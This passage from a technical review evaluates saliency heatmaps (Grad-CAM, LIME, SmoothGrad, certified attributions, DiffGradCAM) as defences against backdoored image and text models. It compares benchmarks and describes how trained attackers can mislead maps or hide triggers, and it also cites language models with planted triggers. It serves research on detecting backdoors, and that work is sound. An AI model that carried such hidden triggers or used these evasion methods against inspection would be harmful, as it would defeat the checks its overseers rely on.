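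They explain this as a conflict between hiding the trigger and making it work. Part of the effect may come from their penalty, which applied to the heat of the whole map. In the ResNet-18 they used, the total heat before ReLU rises and falls with the class score, so training that suppresses all the heat will tend to suppress the score too. Doan and colleagues saw similar trends when they instead pushed the heat away from the trigger or made the map random, but they give no figures for these versions.

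The theorem of Anders and colleagues also gives some reason for doubt. It shows that a model's outputs on realistic images place few limits on its pixel gradients, although it doesn't cover Grad-CAM. An attacker with what Guo and colleagues call full control can try many training schemes and needs only one that works. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023), in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, reported that models altered in training defeated both SentiNet and Februus. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) has since proposed a defence against such models.

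The developers can't exclude this attacker as they did the one who changes every pixel, because both teams aimed to protect models compromised before the defender receives them.

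## Benchmarks of heatmaps on models with planted triggers

A heatmap can miss a trigger even when nobody has interfered with it, so judging an attack's effect requires a baseline miss rate. If Grad-CAM missed a sticker trigger in 40% of images under attack, the attack would have had a much larger effect if the baseline were 2% than if it were 30%. Several research groups have measured such baselines, mostly to compare heatmap methods rather than to defend against backdoors.

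### Why planted triggers make a good test

Researchers usually check a heatmap of an ordinary photograph by deleting the hottest pixels and seeing whether the model's score falls. But the score may fall simply because an image with missing pixels is an unusual input.

With a planted trigger, the experimenter knows what changes the prediction and where it is in the image. The experimenter pastes the trigger into an image that the backdoored network classifies correctly, altering nothing else, and the prediction changes to the target class. To check a heatmap, the experimenter can restore the original pixels wherever the map is hot, which leaves no blank patch.

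In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) benchmarked heatmaps on models with planted triggers. Their opening example is a photograph of a harvester in a field, with the trigger, a yellow square, in the bottom right corner. The backdoored network labels the photograph a tench, a kind of fish, and the heatmap for that label marks the hay instead of the square.

The trigger's known location is an imperfect standard for judging heatmaps. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) object in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that the earlier benchmark can't guarantee that the trigger alone accounts for the change in prediction. For instance, a large square also hides whatever was underneath it, which could itself affect the prediction. The network may also need only part of the trigger, in which case a heatmap that correctly marks just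 that part scores badly against the full square.

### Intersection over union

To score a heatmap, Lin and colleagues ran an edge detector over it and drew the smallest rectangle that contained all the edges. They then compared this box with the true box around the trigger:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one box covers}}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Suppose the trigger is 40 by 40 pixels, and the heatmap's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels too far left and 10 too high. The boxes share 30 by 30 pixels, or 900. Together they cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 900 = 2,300 pixels, so the IoU is 900/2,300, or about 0.39.

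Suppose the heatmap's box is 60 by 60 pixels and contains the whole trigger. The overlap is 1,600 pixels and the combined area is 3,600, so the IoU is 0.44. The two scores are close, but repainting the smaller box leaves 44% of the trigger in the image, while repainting the larger box removes all of it.

Lin and colleagues therefore added the recovering rate. They replaced the pixels inside the heatmap's box with those of the clean original and counted how many images the model then labeled correctly. This measure has the opposite weakness, because a box around the entire picture restores the original and gets the best possible score. A real defender has no clean original to copy from and would have to repaint the area, so the recovering rate measures how well a mask would work if the repainting were perfect.

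### Seven heatmap methods on 36 backdoored networks

The benchmark used the ImageNet architectures VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Eighteen networks had a single target class and a grey square trigger that was 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide and placed either in the bottom right corner or at random. The other eighteen had eight target classes each, with small triggers that differed in colour, shape or texture. Each test used 100 images.

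Four of the seven methods use gradients. Guided Grad-CAM, the only one of the four new to this report, multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. The other three change the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion slides a patch over the image to cover part of it, and feature ablation alters groups of pixels together. LIME hides different parts of the image many times and fits a weighted sum to the resulting outputs.

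These are averages of the published results for the eighteen single-target networks.

| Method | IoU | Recovering rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.46 | 74% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 60% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 74% |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 58% |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 71% |
| LIME | 0.43 | 82% |

No attacker had tried to misdirect any of these heatmaps. Grad-CAM, which SentiNet and Februus rely on, had the lowest IoU. Its recovering rate averaged 88% on ResNet-50, 52% on AlexNet and under 40% on VGG-16.

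On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's boxes tended to cover the whole trigger but were too large. With a 20-pixel trigger in the corner, the recovering rate was 100%, but the IoU was only 0.16, which is what a 50-by-50 box containing the whole trigger would produce. On the other two architectures, Grad-CAM often marked a small area inside the trigger, and the rest still set off the backdoor. Marking only part of the trigger might be good enough for SentiNet, but not for Februus, which has to remove nearly all of it.

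Larger triggers were harder to cover. On VGG-16, gradient saliency marked only the edges of a large square trigger. In one AlexNet example, even a nearly perfect box failed because the few trigger pixels outside it still made the model predict the wrong label.

Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME uncovers the entire trigger region. LIME's average recovering rate of 97% on the eight-target networks partly supports this. But its IoU there averaged 0.34, which suggests that LIME often covered the trigger by marking a much larger area. The box-drawing rule may also explain some of the low IoU scores, because one small highlighted spot in the opposite corner stretches the box across the whole image. A defence that thresholds the heatmap directly, as SentiNet does, would avoid this problem.

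### Comparison with an edge detector

A score of 0.46 is hard to interpret without knowing what a method that ignores the network could score. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) compared heatmap methods with an edge detector, which draws the outlines in a picture without using the classifier.

Researchers planted twelve backdoors in an ImageNet classifier and used the patch triggers to test heatmaps. The patches were 64 by 64 pixels and placed at random positions, with blurred borders to keep the network from just learning to detect sharp edges. A smiley emoji made the network output "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, and a strawberry on a picture of a red wolf made it output "goose" 92.0% of the time. The researchers computed heatmaps with 16 methods on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, for 100 images containing a trigger. They measured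 the correlation between the pixels' heat and the true mask, which is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere.

Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Gradient saliency, LIME and three other methods beat it on average, but by modest margins. The rest, including integrated gradients and guided Grad-CAM, did not beat it on average. Casper and colleagues describe their conditions as ideal because the methods were given images that contained the trigger. A defender who inspects incoming images normally works under the same condition, so the poor results apply directly.

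Pixel correlation is a strict measure, though. A heatmap with equal heat on a quarter of a 64-by-64 trigger, and none elsewhere in a 224-by-224 image, has a correlation of only 0.48, but a defender could still use that heatmap to find the trigger. The study also did not include plain Grad-CAM, so it provides no direct evidence about the maps that SentiNet and Februus use.

Occlusion performed very differently in the two benchmarks. For 60-pixel triggers at random positions, Lin and colleagues measured an IoU between 0.10 and 0.23, among the worst results in their study, but Casper and colleagues found that occlusion was clearly the best method for triggers of almost the same size. Lin and colleagues used default settings and acknowledge that other settings might work better, so the size and step of the covering window may explain much of the gap, and the different measures may explain the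 rest. Neither ranking is reliable enough for a defender to use in choosing a method.

### Heat on a cue that the model ignores

A defender needs a heatmap that highlights the trigger but does not highlight a harmless sticker. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the second requirement in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using spurious cues, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to it.

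One cue was a hospital tag, which the researchers added to hand X-rays of children before puberty. A model trained to estimate bone age from these X-rays learned to rely on the tag. To confirm this, they added the tag to images that the model had put in other classes, and accepted the model only if more than 85% of them switched to the tag's class. Such a tag works like a trigger. For comparison, they trained normal models on which no cue switched more than 10% of the images.

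Each heatmap's score is its structural similarity to an ideal map, which has heat only on the tag. All the images in this table contain the tag.

| Task and method | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age, gradient saliency | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Bone age, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays, gradient saliency | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee X-rays, integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
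| Dog breeds, gradient saliency | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The heatmaps resembled the ideal map almost as much when the model ignored the tag, and for dog breeds gradient saliency resembled it slightly more. The similarity scores in both columns may be too high, because two mostly dark pictures resemble each other wherever they are dark. Even so, comparing the columns suggests that heatmaps highlight a conspicuous patch whether or not the model uses it, and that high scores on a trigger benchmark may partly reflect this. Xu and colleagues saw no such effect when they gave a clean network images with a trigger added, but they used Grad-CAM, which Adebayo and colleagues did not test.

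A defender should therefore not treat heat on a sticker as proof of a backdoor. SentiNet guards against this error by pasting the highlighted region onto clean images.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether explanations reveal a cue that users do not already suspect. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave the defective model a median rating of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about spurious cues. Those who saw only the predictions gave it a median of 4. The heatmaps made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model.

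*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown cues. Its evidence comes from comparing models that rely on a cue with models that don't. A defender who has one suspect model and no trustworthy counterpart can't make that comparison.

### A chest X-ray and a middle layer

Medical images seem well suited to heatmap inspection, because a radiologist knows where a disease should appear. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in DenseNet-121, a convolutional network. They used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 diseases. Their trigger was a black square of at most 4 by 4 pixels, and even a single black pixel could activate the backdoor.

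For a clean X-ray, the Grad-CAM heatmap centred on the lungs. When the researchers added the trigger at the centre of the image, over the breastbone, the heatmap from the last convolutional layer shifted towards it. The heatmap from layer 207 followed the trigger more closely.

The feature maps of layer 207 have the same dimensions as those of the last layer, so a finer grid can't explain the improvement. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that a few black pixels are a low-level feature, which earlier layers detect better. Cells in earlier layers also have smaller receptive fields, so the heat should lie closer to the pixels that cause it. For the same reason, using a middle layer might make it harder for a patch attacker to create hot features far from the patch, but the study did not test such an attacker.

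The evidence is a set of maps for one image at three stages of training. Nwadike and colleagues did not measure how often the heatmaps highlighted the trigger. The middle layer also showed some unexplained hot spots on the clean X-ray. The researchers could see the shift because they had the same X-ray without the trigger, which a radiologist would not have.

### Architecture and the kind of backdoor

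A stronger test of location is to cover the hottest spot and check whether the backdoor still works. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) did this with 30-by-30-pixel triggers on ImageNet, using models that divide an image into tiles and learn how much weight each tile should give the others. They placed a black square the size of the trigger over the hottest point of each map.

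| Network | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% |
| ViT-Base (transformer) | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| CaiT (transformer) | 83.9% | 31.0% | 85.3% | 74.2% |

On the transformers, the square usually covered enough of the trigger to stop the attack. On the convolutional networks it hardly helped, although the attacker had done nothing to mislead the heatmap. The square still lowered these networks' accuracy on clean images by more than ten points, which suggests that their heatmaps highlighted the real object but not the trigger.

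Februus got much better results with Grad-CAM on convolutional networks than Subramanya and colleagues did, and the kind of backdoor may be one reason. Their attack used doctored training images that do not show the trigger, and they retrained only the last layer of each network, so the earlier layers could not learn a feature dedicated to the trigger. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same procedure produced triggers that were easy to find in transformers. But the researchers also changed the heatmap method, using Grad-CAM and a related gradient method for convolutional networks and a method that combines gradients with attention weights for transformers.

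Transformers may lose their advantage against an attacker who knows the defence. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites later adaptive attacks that evade detection-based defences for these networks. Methods also don't always work on newer systems. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) finds SentiNet-style saliency of limited use for language models that accept images, and looks for triggers in their attention maps instead.

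*LLM Forensics* (2026) tests gradient scores inside language models with a planted trigger that makes them switch to French. It scores each internal feature by its gradient times its activation. As with pixels in image heatmaps, a feature can score highly even though changing it does not control the backdoor. This can happen in late layers when the feature helps produce the French output.

### Triggers with no location

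All the location scores above assume that the trigger is small and in one place. Lin and colleagues write the insertion of a trigger pattern $\Delta$ into an image $x$ as

$$x' = (1 - M)\cdot x + M\cdot\Delta$$

where $M$ gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. For a sticker, $M$ is 1 inside a square and 0 elsewhere. For a blended trigger, $M$ might be 0.1 everywhere, so that each pixel is nine tenths photograph and one tenth pattern. The true box is then the whole image. A heatmap that is hot everywhere gets a perfect IoU of 1 but tells the defender nothing.

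A spread-out trigger can also control the prediction while each of its pixels has a low heatmap value. Suppose a score is a weighted sum over 50,000 pixels. A blended trigger contributes 10 to the score, spread evenly, so each pixel contributes 0.0002. A real object contributes 5 from 5,000 pixels, or 0.001 each. Pixels on the object then contribute 0.0012 in total, six times as much as those in the background. The heatmap looks like an ordinary map of the object, even though the trigger supplies two thirds of the score.

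Warping doesn't fit the formula, because it shifts the photograph's pixels slightly and adds no pattern. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests its defence on seven attacks, including a warp, a blended picture, a low-frequency change and a trigger that differs for every image. None of these four has a sticker-like region to cut out.

A normal-looking heatmap is therefore weak evidence that an image is clean. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) presents Grad-CAM maps that look much the same with and without a very faint trigger. Adebayo and colleagues similarly found that all their heatmap methods struggled to show that a model relied on a blurred background, even though the researchers knew exactly where the blur was. Abbasi and colleagues recommend combining patch localisers with deeper inspection of suspicious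 models.

### How often researchers test informed attackers

The benchmarks measure heatmaps that nobody has attacked, so evidence about informed attackers has to come from tests of complete defences. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and found that about 58% of the defences considered an adaptive attacker. The share was about 55% at artificial intelligence conferences and 67% at security conferences. These figures contradict the claim in the review's introduction that researchers "almost never" test defences against such attackers.

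The 58% is the share of papers that considered an informed attacker. It doesn't measure how hard the attacker tried or whether the defence held. SentiNet would meet this criterion with tests on a single untampered network.

The choice of triggers also favours the defences. The two most common attacks in the reviewed papers are the visible patch from *BadNets* and a blended image. Only nine of the 183 papers report how stealthy the attacks were. About 73% of the defences use MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% use ImageNet. Abad and colleagues tested 15 defences themselves and found that simple triggers confined to one area were generally easier to handle, and that many defences that worked on small images failed on ImageNet.

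These figures describe the field as a whole more than heatmap defences. The review covers nine leading conferences, and neither SentiNet nor Februus appeared at any of them. Neither is among the 15 defences the reviewers tested, so the review provides no independent check on the developers' results.

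## Trials of smoothed and certified heatmaps

Small changes to an image can move a gradient heatmap because the gradient changes quickly between neighbouring images. A defender can therefore try a map that changes more slowly. Early remedies smooth the network, average the map over noisy copies of the image, or train the network to keep its maps stable. Newer remedies come with proofs that an attacker cannot alter certain parts of a map. Most tests used ordinary images without triggers, so they mainly measure whether a map stays stable.

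### Replacing ReLU with softplus

The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 when its input $z$ crosses zero. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed computing the heatmap on a copy of the network that uses softplus instead, the same substitution that helps attackers search for perturbations. The slope of a softplus unit changes gradually:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta z}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how abruptly the unit switches on. When $z$ rises from −0.1 to 0.1, the slope goes from 0.00005 to 0.99995 with $\beta = 100$, almost the same jump as with ReLU, but only from 0.475 to 0.525 with $\beta = 1$. Dombrowski and colleagues' limit on how far a rescaled gradient can turn is proportional to $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ tightens it. They found that a value around 1 worked well in practice. The original ReLU network still makes the prediction, so the defender loses no accuracy and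 doesn't need to retrain.

The two-unit network from the mathematical section shows the effect of replacing ReLU with softplus. With ReLU, a move from (0.009, −0.011) to (0.010, −0.009) changed the heat of the two inputs from (0.71, 0.71) to (1.41, 0). With softplus and $\beta = 1$, the heat is about (0.71, 0.00) at both points. The smoothed map is stable, but at the first point it gives the second input almost no heat, although the ReLU network is equally sensitive to both inputs there. A smoothed map shows the sensitivity of the smoothed copy, which can differ from that of the network that made the prediction.

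Lowering $\beta$ brought the heatmaps of manipulated photographs closer to the originals for every method tested. The researchers then ran 100 targeted attacks on the smoothed heatmaps, as an informed attacker would. The resulting heatmaps resembled their targets much less than those from attacks on the unsmoothed methods, although the changes to the photographs were about as visible or more visible.

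### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, also smooths the jump in a ReLU unit's slope. If the noise in the unit's input has a standard deviation of 1, a unit at $z = -0.1$ is on in 46% of the copies and a unit at $z = 0.1$ is on in 54%. The average slope therefore rises gradually, much as it does with softplus. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad and softplus give identical gradients for a single ReLU unit if the noise follows a particular bell-like distribution. For deeper networks, they observed only that the maps look similar.

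SmoothGrad resisted direct attacks about as well as softplus smoothing. But it needs a forward and a backward pass for each noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50 copies, whereas softplus needs one of each.

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* links the smoothness of a model's decision surface to whether an attack on one heatmap method also changes the heatmaps from other methods. A defender who compares two gradient methods on the same unsmoothed network may therefore learn little from their agreement about whether the heatmaps were manipulated.

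### Training the network to keep its maps steady

A defender who trains the model can include the stability of the heatmap in the training objective. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, used integrated gradients for this, with the training image $x$ as the baseline and a slightly perturbed image $x'$ as the end of the path. Training minimises

$$\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \big\lVert IG(x, x') \big\rVert$$

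where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, $IG$ divides the change in the loss among the pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. At each step, the training procedure looks for the nearby image that changes the attributions most, then adjusts the network to reduce that change.

Chen and colleagues proved that this becomes ordinary adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images, if $\lambda$ is 1 and the size of the map is the plain sum of its values. Increases and decreases can cancel in a plain sum. If the attribution rises by 3 on a sticker and falls by 3 on the sky, the plain sum is zero, but the sum of absolute values is 6. Adversarial training therefore gives some control over a network's heatmaps, but the control can be weak.

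Chen and colleagues' opening example is a photograph of a windflower that every network in the comparison classifies correctly. After an attack, the map of the ordinarily trained network kept 0.1% of its 1,000 hottest pixels, while the maps of two networks trained with the new penalty kept 58.8% and 60.1%. Kendall's correlation between the maps before and after the attack was 0.26 for the ordinary network and 0.67 and 0.70 for the other two. One photograph can't show the typical effect, but Chen and colleagues also report consistent improvements over adversarial training on images of digits, clothes, German traffic signs and flowers. They found that the penalty was still much larger than the ordinary loss when training stopped, which suggests that the optimiser had not fully solved the problem.

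*Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) notes that this and related training methods make maps more robust in experiments, but that none of them can guarantee robustness. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared several training methods on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, using Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. An explicit penalty on curvature gave the highest accuracy but took about four times as long to train as their own method. They also question how much softplus can help vision transformers, which already use the smooth activation function GELU.

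Mehrpanah and colleagues train with a larger learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. Large steps tend to move the weights out of sharp valleys in the loss and into flatter ones. The researchers prove that, under idealised assumptions, this flatness carries over from the weights to the pixels, which lowers the expected curvature that moves a heatmap. They observe that earlier work rarely reports how strongly the stability of heatmaps depends on such settings. Some of the differences between older remedies may therefore come from how researchers trained the networks.

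Maps made from a transformer's attention weights often don't get this benefit. Standard attention gives each tile of an image a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If training lets nearly all of the weight gather on one tile, an attacker may be able to move it to another, whereas weights that must stay nearly even can't change much. Larger learning rates allow more concentration, so they can make attention maps easier to manipulate. Mehrpanah and colleagues restored the benefit by changing the architecture to use a form of attention whose weights have no fixed total.

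### How a pixel-level certificate works

All of these remedies leave open the possibility of a better attack. A certificate rules out every attack below a stated size. Anani and colleagues produce one for individual pixels, and their procedure works with any heatmap method because it uses only the finished maps:

1. *Sparsify.* Rank the pixels by heat and give the top $K$% the value 1 and the others 0. $K$ might be 50 or 10.
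2. *Add noise.* Make 100 copies of the image, add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.15$ to every value, and compute a sparse map for each copy.
3. *Vote.* For each pixel, count how many of the 100 maps give it a 1.
4. *Certify or abstain.* If statistics show that one of the two values would win more than a share $\tau = 0.75$ of all possible noisy copies, certify the pixel as important or unimportant. Otherwise, leave it undecided.

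Here is an invented result for four pixels with $K = 50$.

| Pixel | Maps that place it in the top half | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99 of 100 | Certified important |
| B | 81 of 100 | Undecided |
| C | 55 of 100 | Undecided |
| D | 1 of 100 | Certified unimportant |

Pixel B gets 81 of 100 votes but still fails, because a pixel whose true vote share is 75% or less could get 81 by chance. Anani and colleagues allow an error probability of 0.1%, so even a pixel tested alone needs at least 89 votes.

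The guarantee covers every change to the image whose $\ell_2$ size is below a radius $R$. The $\ell_2$ size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(0.75) = 0.674$ is the number of standard deviations below which 75% of a bell curve lies. This gives $R = 0.15 \times 0.674 = 0.10$. The proof rests on the overlap between two clouds of noisy images, one around the original and one around the attacked image. If the attacker moves the image by less than $R$, the clouds overlap so much that a share of 75% can't fall below 50%. The pixel therefore keeps its majority.

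A higher threshold or more noise gives a larger radius, but both have drawbacks. When Anani and colleagues raised the threshold $\tau$ to 0.95, certification fell to zero for all methods. Even a unanimous vote couldn't have met the standard, because a pixel with a true share of exactly 95% would get all 100 votes about 0.6% of the time, which is more than the allowed error.

### Results for twelve methods

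Anani and colleagues certified twelve heatmap methods on five ImageNet networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-152, Wide ResNet-50-2, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. (Two methods had no version for the transformer.) They used 100 images that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 had both classified with high confidence. For each method they computed one map at the image's resolution and one on the grid of the network's final layer.

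Gradient saliency, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and gradient times input left almost every pixel undecided on ResNet-18 at full resolution. RISE was the most certifiable method, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and scores each pixel by the outputs when that pixel is visible. All methods did better on the final layer, including Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM and its relatives did worse on the transformer than on the convolutional networks. Larger radii generally left more pixels undecided.

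A defender who removes only the pixels certified as important may leave part of the trigger among the undecided ones. If the map comes from plain gradients, removing the undecided pixels as well would remove nearly the whole image.

To test whether heatmaps highlight the right place, the researchers arranged four photographs of different classes in a 2-by-2 grid and asked for the heatmap of one class. They measured the share of certified important pixels that lay in the right photograph, which would be 25% by chance. On the final layer of ResNet-18, Grad-CAM was nearly perfect when $K$ was 10. This is encouraging for defences that use Grad-CAM, but a photograph is a far larger target than a sticker, and the researchers did not plant a competing pattern in the other photographs.

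The certificate also takes 100 times as much computation as a single heatmap. Grad-CAM needs 100 forward and backward passes per image, and RISE, which used 6,000 random masks for each map, needs 600,000 runs of the network. Anani and colleagues say they used only 100 images because sampling takes so much computation.

### The size of the certified changes

The experiments used radii of 0.10, 0.17 and 0.22. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the table compares these radii with the changes that the attackers in this report make.

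| Change to a 224 by 224 colour image | $\ell_2$ size |
|---|---|
| Largest certified radius | 0.22 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1.7 |
| 8 of 255 brightness levels in every value | 12.2 |
| A 32 by 32 sticker that changes each value by half its range | 27.7 |

The image has 150,528 values, so an attacker who changes each one by the usual limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255 makes a change of Euclidean size $\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 8/255 \approx 12.2$. This is 55 times the largest certified radius and 122 times the standard radius of 0.10. The standard radius allows a change of one level in 650 of the values, or less than a tenth of a level in all of them. If the radius instead applies to pixel values divided by their standard deviation, as is common for ImageNet networks, it covers even smaller changes.

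Better tuning won't close this gap. Certifying a change of 12.2 at the same threshold would require noise with a standard deviation of 18, on images whose values run only from 0 to 1. The certificate is even further from covering a patch attack, since turning a single pixel from black to white is a change nearly eight times the largest certified radius.

The voted maps may withstand attacks that make much larger changes than anyone can certify, just as smoothed maps resisted the attacks on them. But a guarantee against visible stickers must cover changes of any size to a limited number of parts of the image.

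### Certifying that the map finds the changed parts

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) provides a guarantee of this kind for an attack that more closely resembles a trigger. Most research on fragile heatmaps concerns an attacker who changes the heatmap but not the prediction, whereas an attacker with a trigger changes the prediction and wants the heatmap not to highlight the trigger.

The method works with a classifier that never sees a whole input. It divides the input into $d$ features, such as the words of a text or the tiles of an image, and shows a base model many random subsets of $k$ features. The class with the most votes becomes the prediction $\hat y$. The importance of feature $i$ comes from the same votes:

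$$\alpha_i = \frac1d\,\Pr\big(\text{the base model answers } \hat y \;\big|\; \text{the subset contains } i\big)$$

An attacker can influence only the subsets that contain a changed feature. To change the winning class, the attacker must convert enough of these subsets to the new class, and each conversion raises the importance of a changed feature for that class.

Suppose a traffic-sign image has 256 tiles and the base model sees subsets of 13, so each tile appears in 5.1% of the subsets. On the clean image, "stop" wins 44% of the votes and "speed limit" 40%. To make "speed limit" win, an attacker who covers one tile with a sticker must switch at least 2% of all subsets from "stop" to "speed limit". Only subsets containing the sticker's tile can change, so at least 39% of them must switch. If 40% of that tile's subsets voted for "speed limit" before, about 79% do so now. A clean tile shares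 only 4.7% of its subsets with the sticker, so its share of "speed limit" votes can rise by at most 4.7 percentage points. The sticker's tile must therefore rank as the most important unless some clean tile already had a very high share of "speed limit" votes.

Wang and Jia first tested the method on text. They trained BERT, a language model, to classify reviews and news, planted a backdoor in it, and inserted the trigger word "cf" three times into each test text. The five words ranked most important included 97.5% of the inserted triggers in short film reviews, 89.2% in long ones and 92.9% in news items. Shapley values, a standard method, found 49.1% in the long reviews.

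The image trials used tiles of 14 by 14 pixels, kept 5% of them in each subset, and marked the most important 5%. The table gives the average share of changed tiles that the marked region is guaranteed to contain if the attack changes the prediction.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | 1 tile changed | 3 tiles changed | 5 tiles changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| Imagenette | 94% | 96% | 89% | 84% |
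| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

These guarantees are strong compared with a radius of 0.22, because they hold even if the attacker completely replaces the contents of the changed tiles. The proof assumes nothing about the base model, so it also holds for a backdoored model.

However, a sticker of 32 by 32 pixels touches more than five tiles. It touches at least nine, and up to 16 if its edges don't line up with the grid. The calculation also needs the votes on the clean image, which a defender who receives a suspicious image doesn't have. The percentages therefore describe how well the system protects a test set, and the defender can't certify each incoming image the same way.

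The explanation and its certificate take less than half a second per image, but only after the base model has run 10,000 times to collect the votes. Wang and Jia treat those runs as already done, which is fair if the defender already uses such a classifier. A defender who now runs a network once per image would need far more computation, and two of the three accuracies in the table are low for a traffic camera. The base model must also classify an image from a twentieth of its tiles, so Wang and Jia fine-tuned theirs to do so.

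### Using differences between class scores

None of the pixel-smoothing methods addresses an attacker who trained the model to produce misleading maps. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, propose a defence for Grad-CAM against this attacker. Their map uses the usual Grad-CAM formula but replaces the score of class $c$ with its lead over the average of the other $C - 1$ scores:

$$\Delta_c = S_c - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \ne c} S_j$$

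This difference cancels any function that an attacker adds equally to every score, as in the manipulation Srinivas and Fleuret described. The formula equals $C/(C-1)$ times the difference between the score and the average of all the scores, so for plain Grad-CAM it applies the correction given in the mathematical section. Piland and colleagues also tried subtracting the highest rival score, or a smooth version of it, but on untampered networks those maps often differed from Grad-CAM's. The version with the average matched Grad-CAM almost exactly and took no longer to compute.

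They then fine-tuned four ImageNet networks to produce misleading maps and measured how much the maps of 5,000 images changed. The values are mean squared differences between maps scaled from 0 to 1. Lower is better, because it means the maps changed less. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each cell of a feature map separately.

| Network | Grad-CAM | DiffGradCAM | Grad-CAM++ | DiffGradCAM++ |
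|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.102 | 0.046 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.232 | 0.057 | 0.063 | 0.052 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.255 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.111 | 0.115 | 0.148 | 0.144 |

Using the difference between scores instead of a single score reduced the change in the Grad-CAM map by 55% to 84% on three networks, but made no improvement on ConvNeXt. Grad-CAM++ did about as well without differences, and adding them helped it only slightly, so the use of a single score can't be the only cause of the weakness.

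Piland and colleagues state that their maps are not susceptible to models trained to mislead, but these numbers don't support so strong a claim. The maps still changed, and the results include no model trained specifically to mislead DiffGradCAM. An attacker who knew about the method would try to train one, and could alter the differences between scores as well as the scores themselves.

### A stable map can still miss the trigger

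Apart from the location tests and the text experiments, these trials mostly give higher scores to maps that change less. Anani and colleagues found an extreme case on the final layer of the convolutional networks, where gradient saliency and guided backpropagation had the highest certification rates of all but located the right photograph no better than chance. Both methods produced almost the same grid-like pattern whatever the image contained, so noise changed their maps very little.

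A certificate can fail in the same way on a trigger. Take the saturated detector from the first section, where $x$ is the amount of yellow on a stop sign, and add a background pixel $b$ with a tiny influence:

$$f(x, b) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x) + 0.01\,b$$

When the sticker is large ($x = 2$), the slope is 0 for the sticker and 0.01 for the background pixel. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 almost never brings $x$ below 1, where the sticker's slope would be nonzero, so all 100 noisy maps agree. The procedure therefore certifies the background pixel as important and the sticker as unimportant, even though removing the sticker would lower the score by 1 and removing the background pixel would lower it by at most 0.01.

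Softplus with $\beta = 1$ would reveal this sticker, because the unit switches off so gradually that the slope at $x = 2$ is still 0.27. With $\beta = 10$ the slope is 0.00005, and the background is again hotter than the sticker. Smoothing can therefore correct a map as well as steady it, but whether it does depends on $\beta$, which the defender has to choose without knowing the trigger.

The pixel-level certificate also covers only changes to the image, not to the model. If an attacker trained the model so that its gradients are small at the trigger and large on a harmless part of the scene, the heatmap for every noisy copy could highlight that part, and the defender would certify the wrong mask.

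## Trials of defences that test the highlighted region

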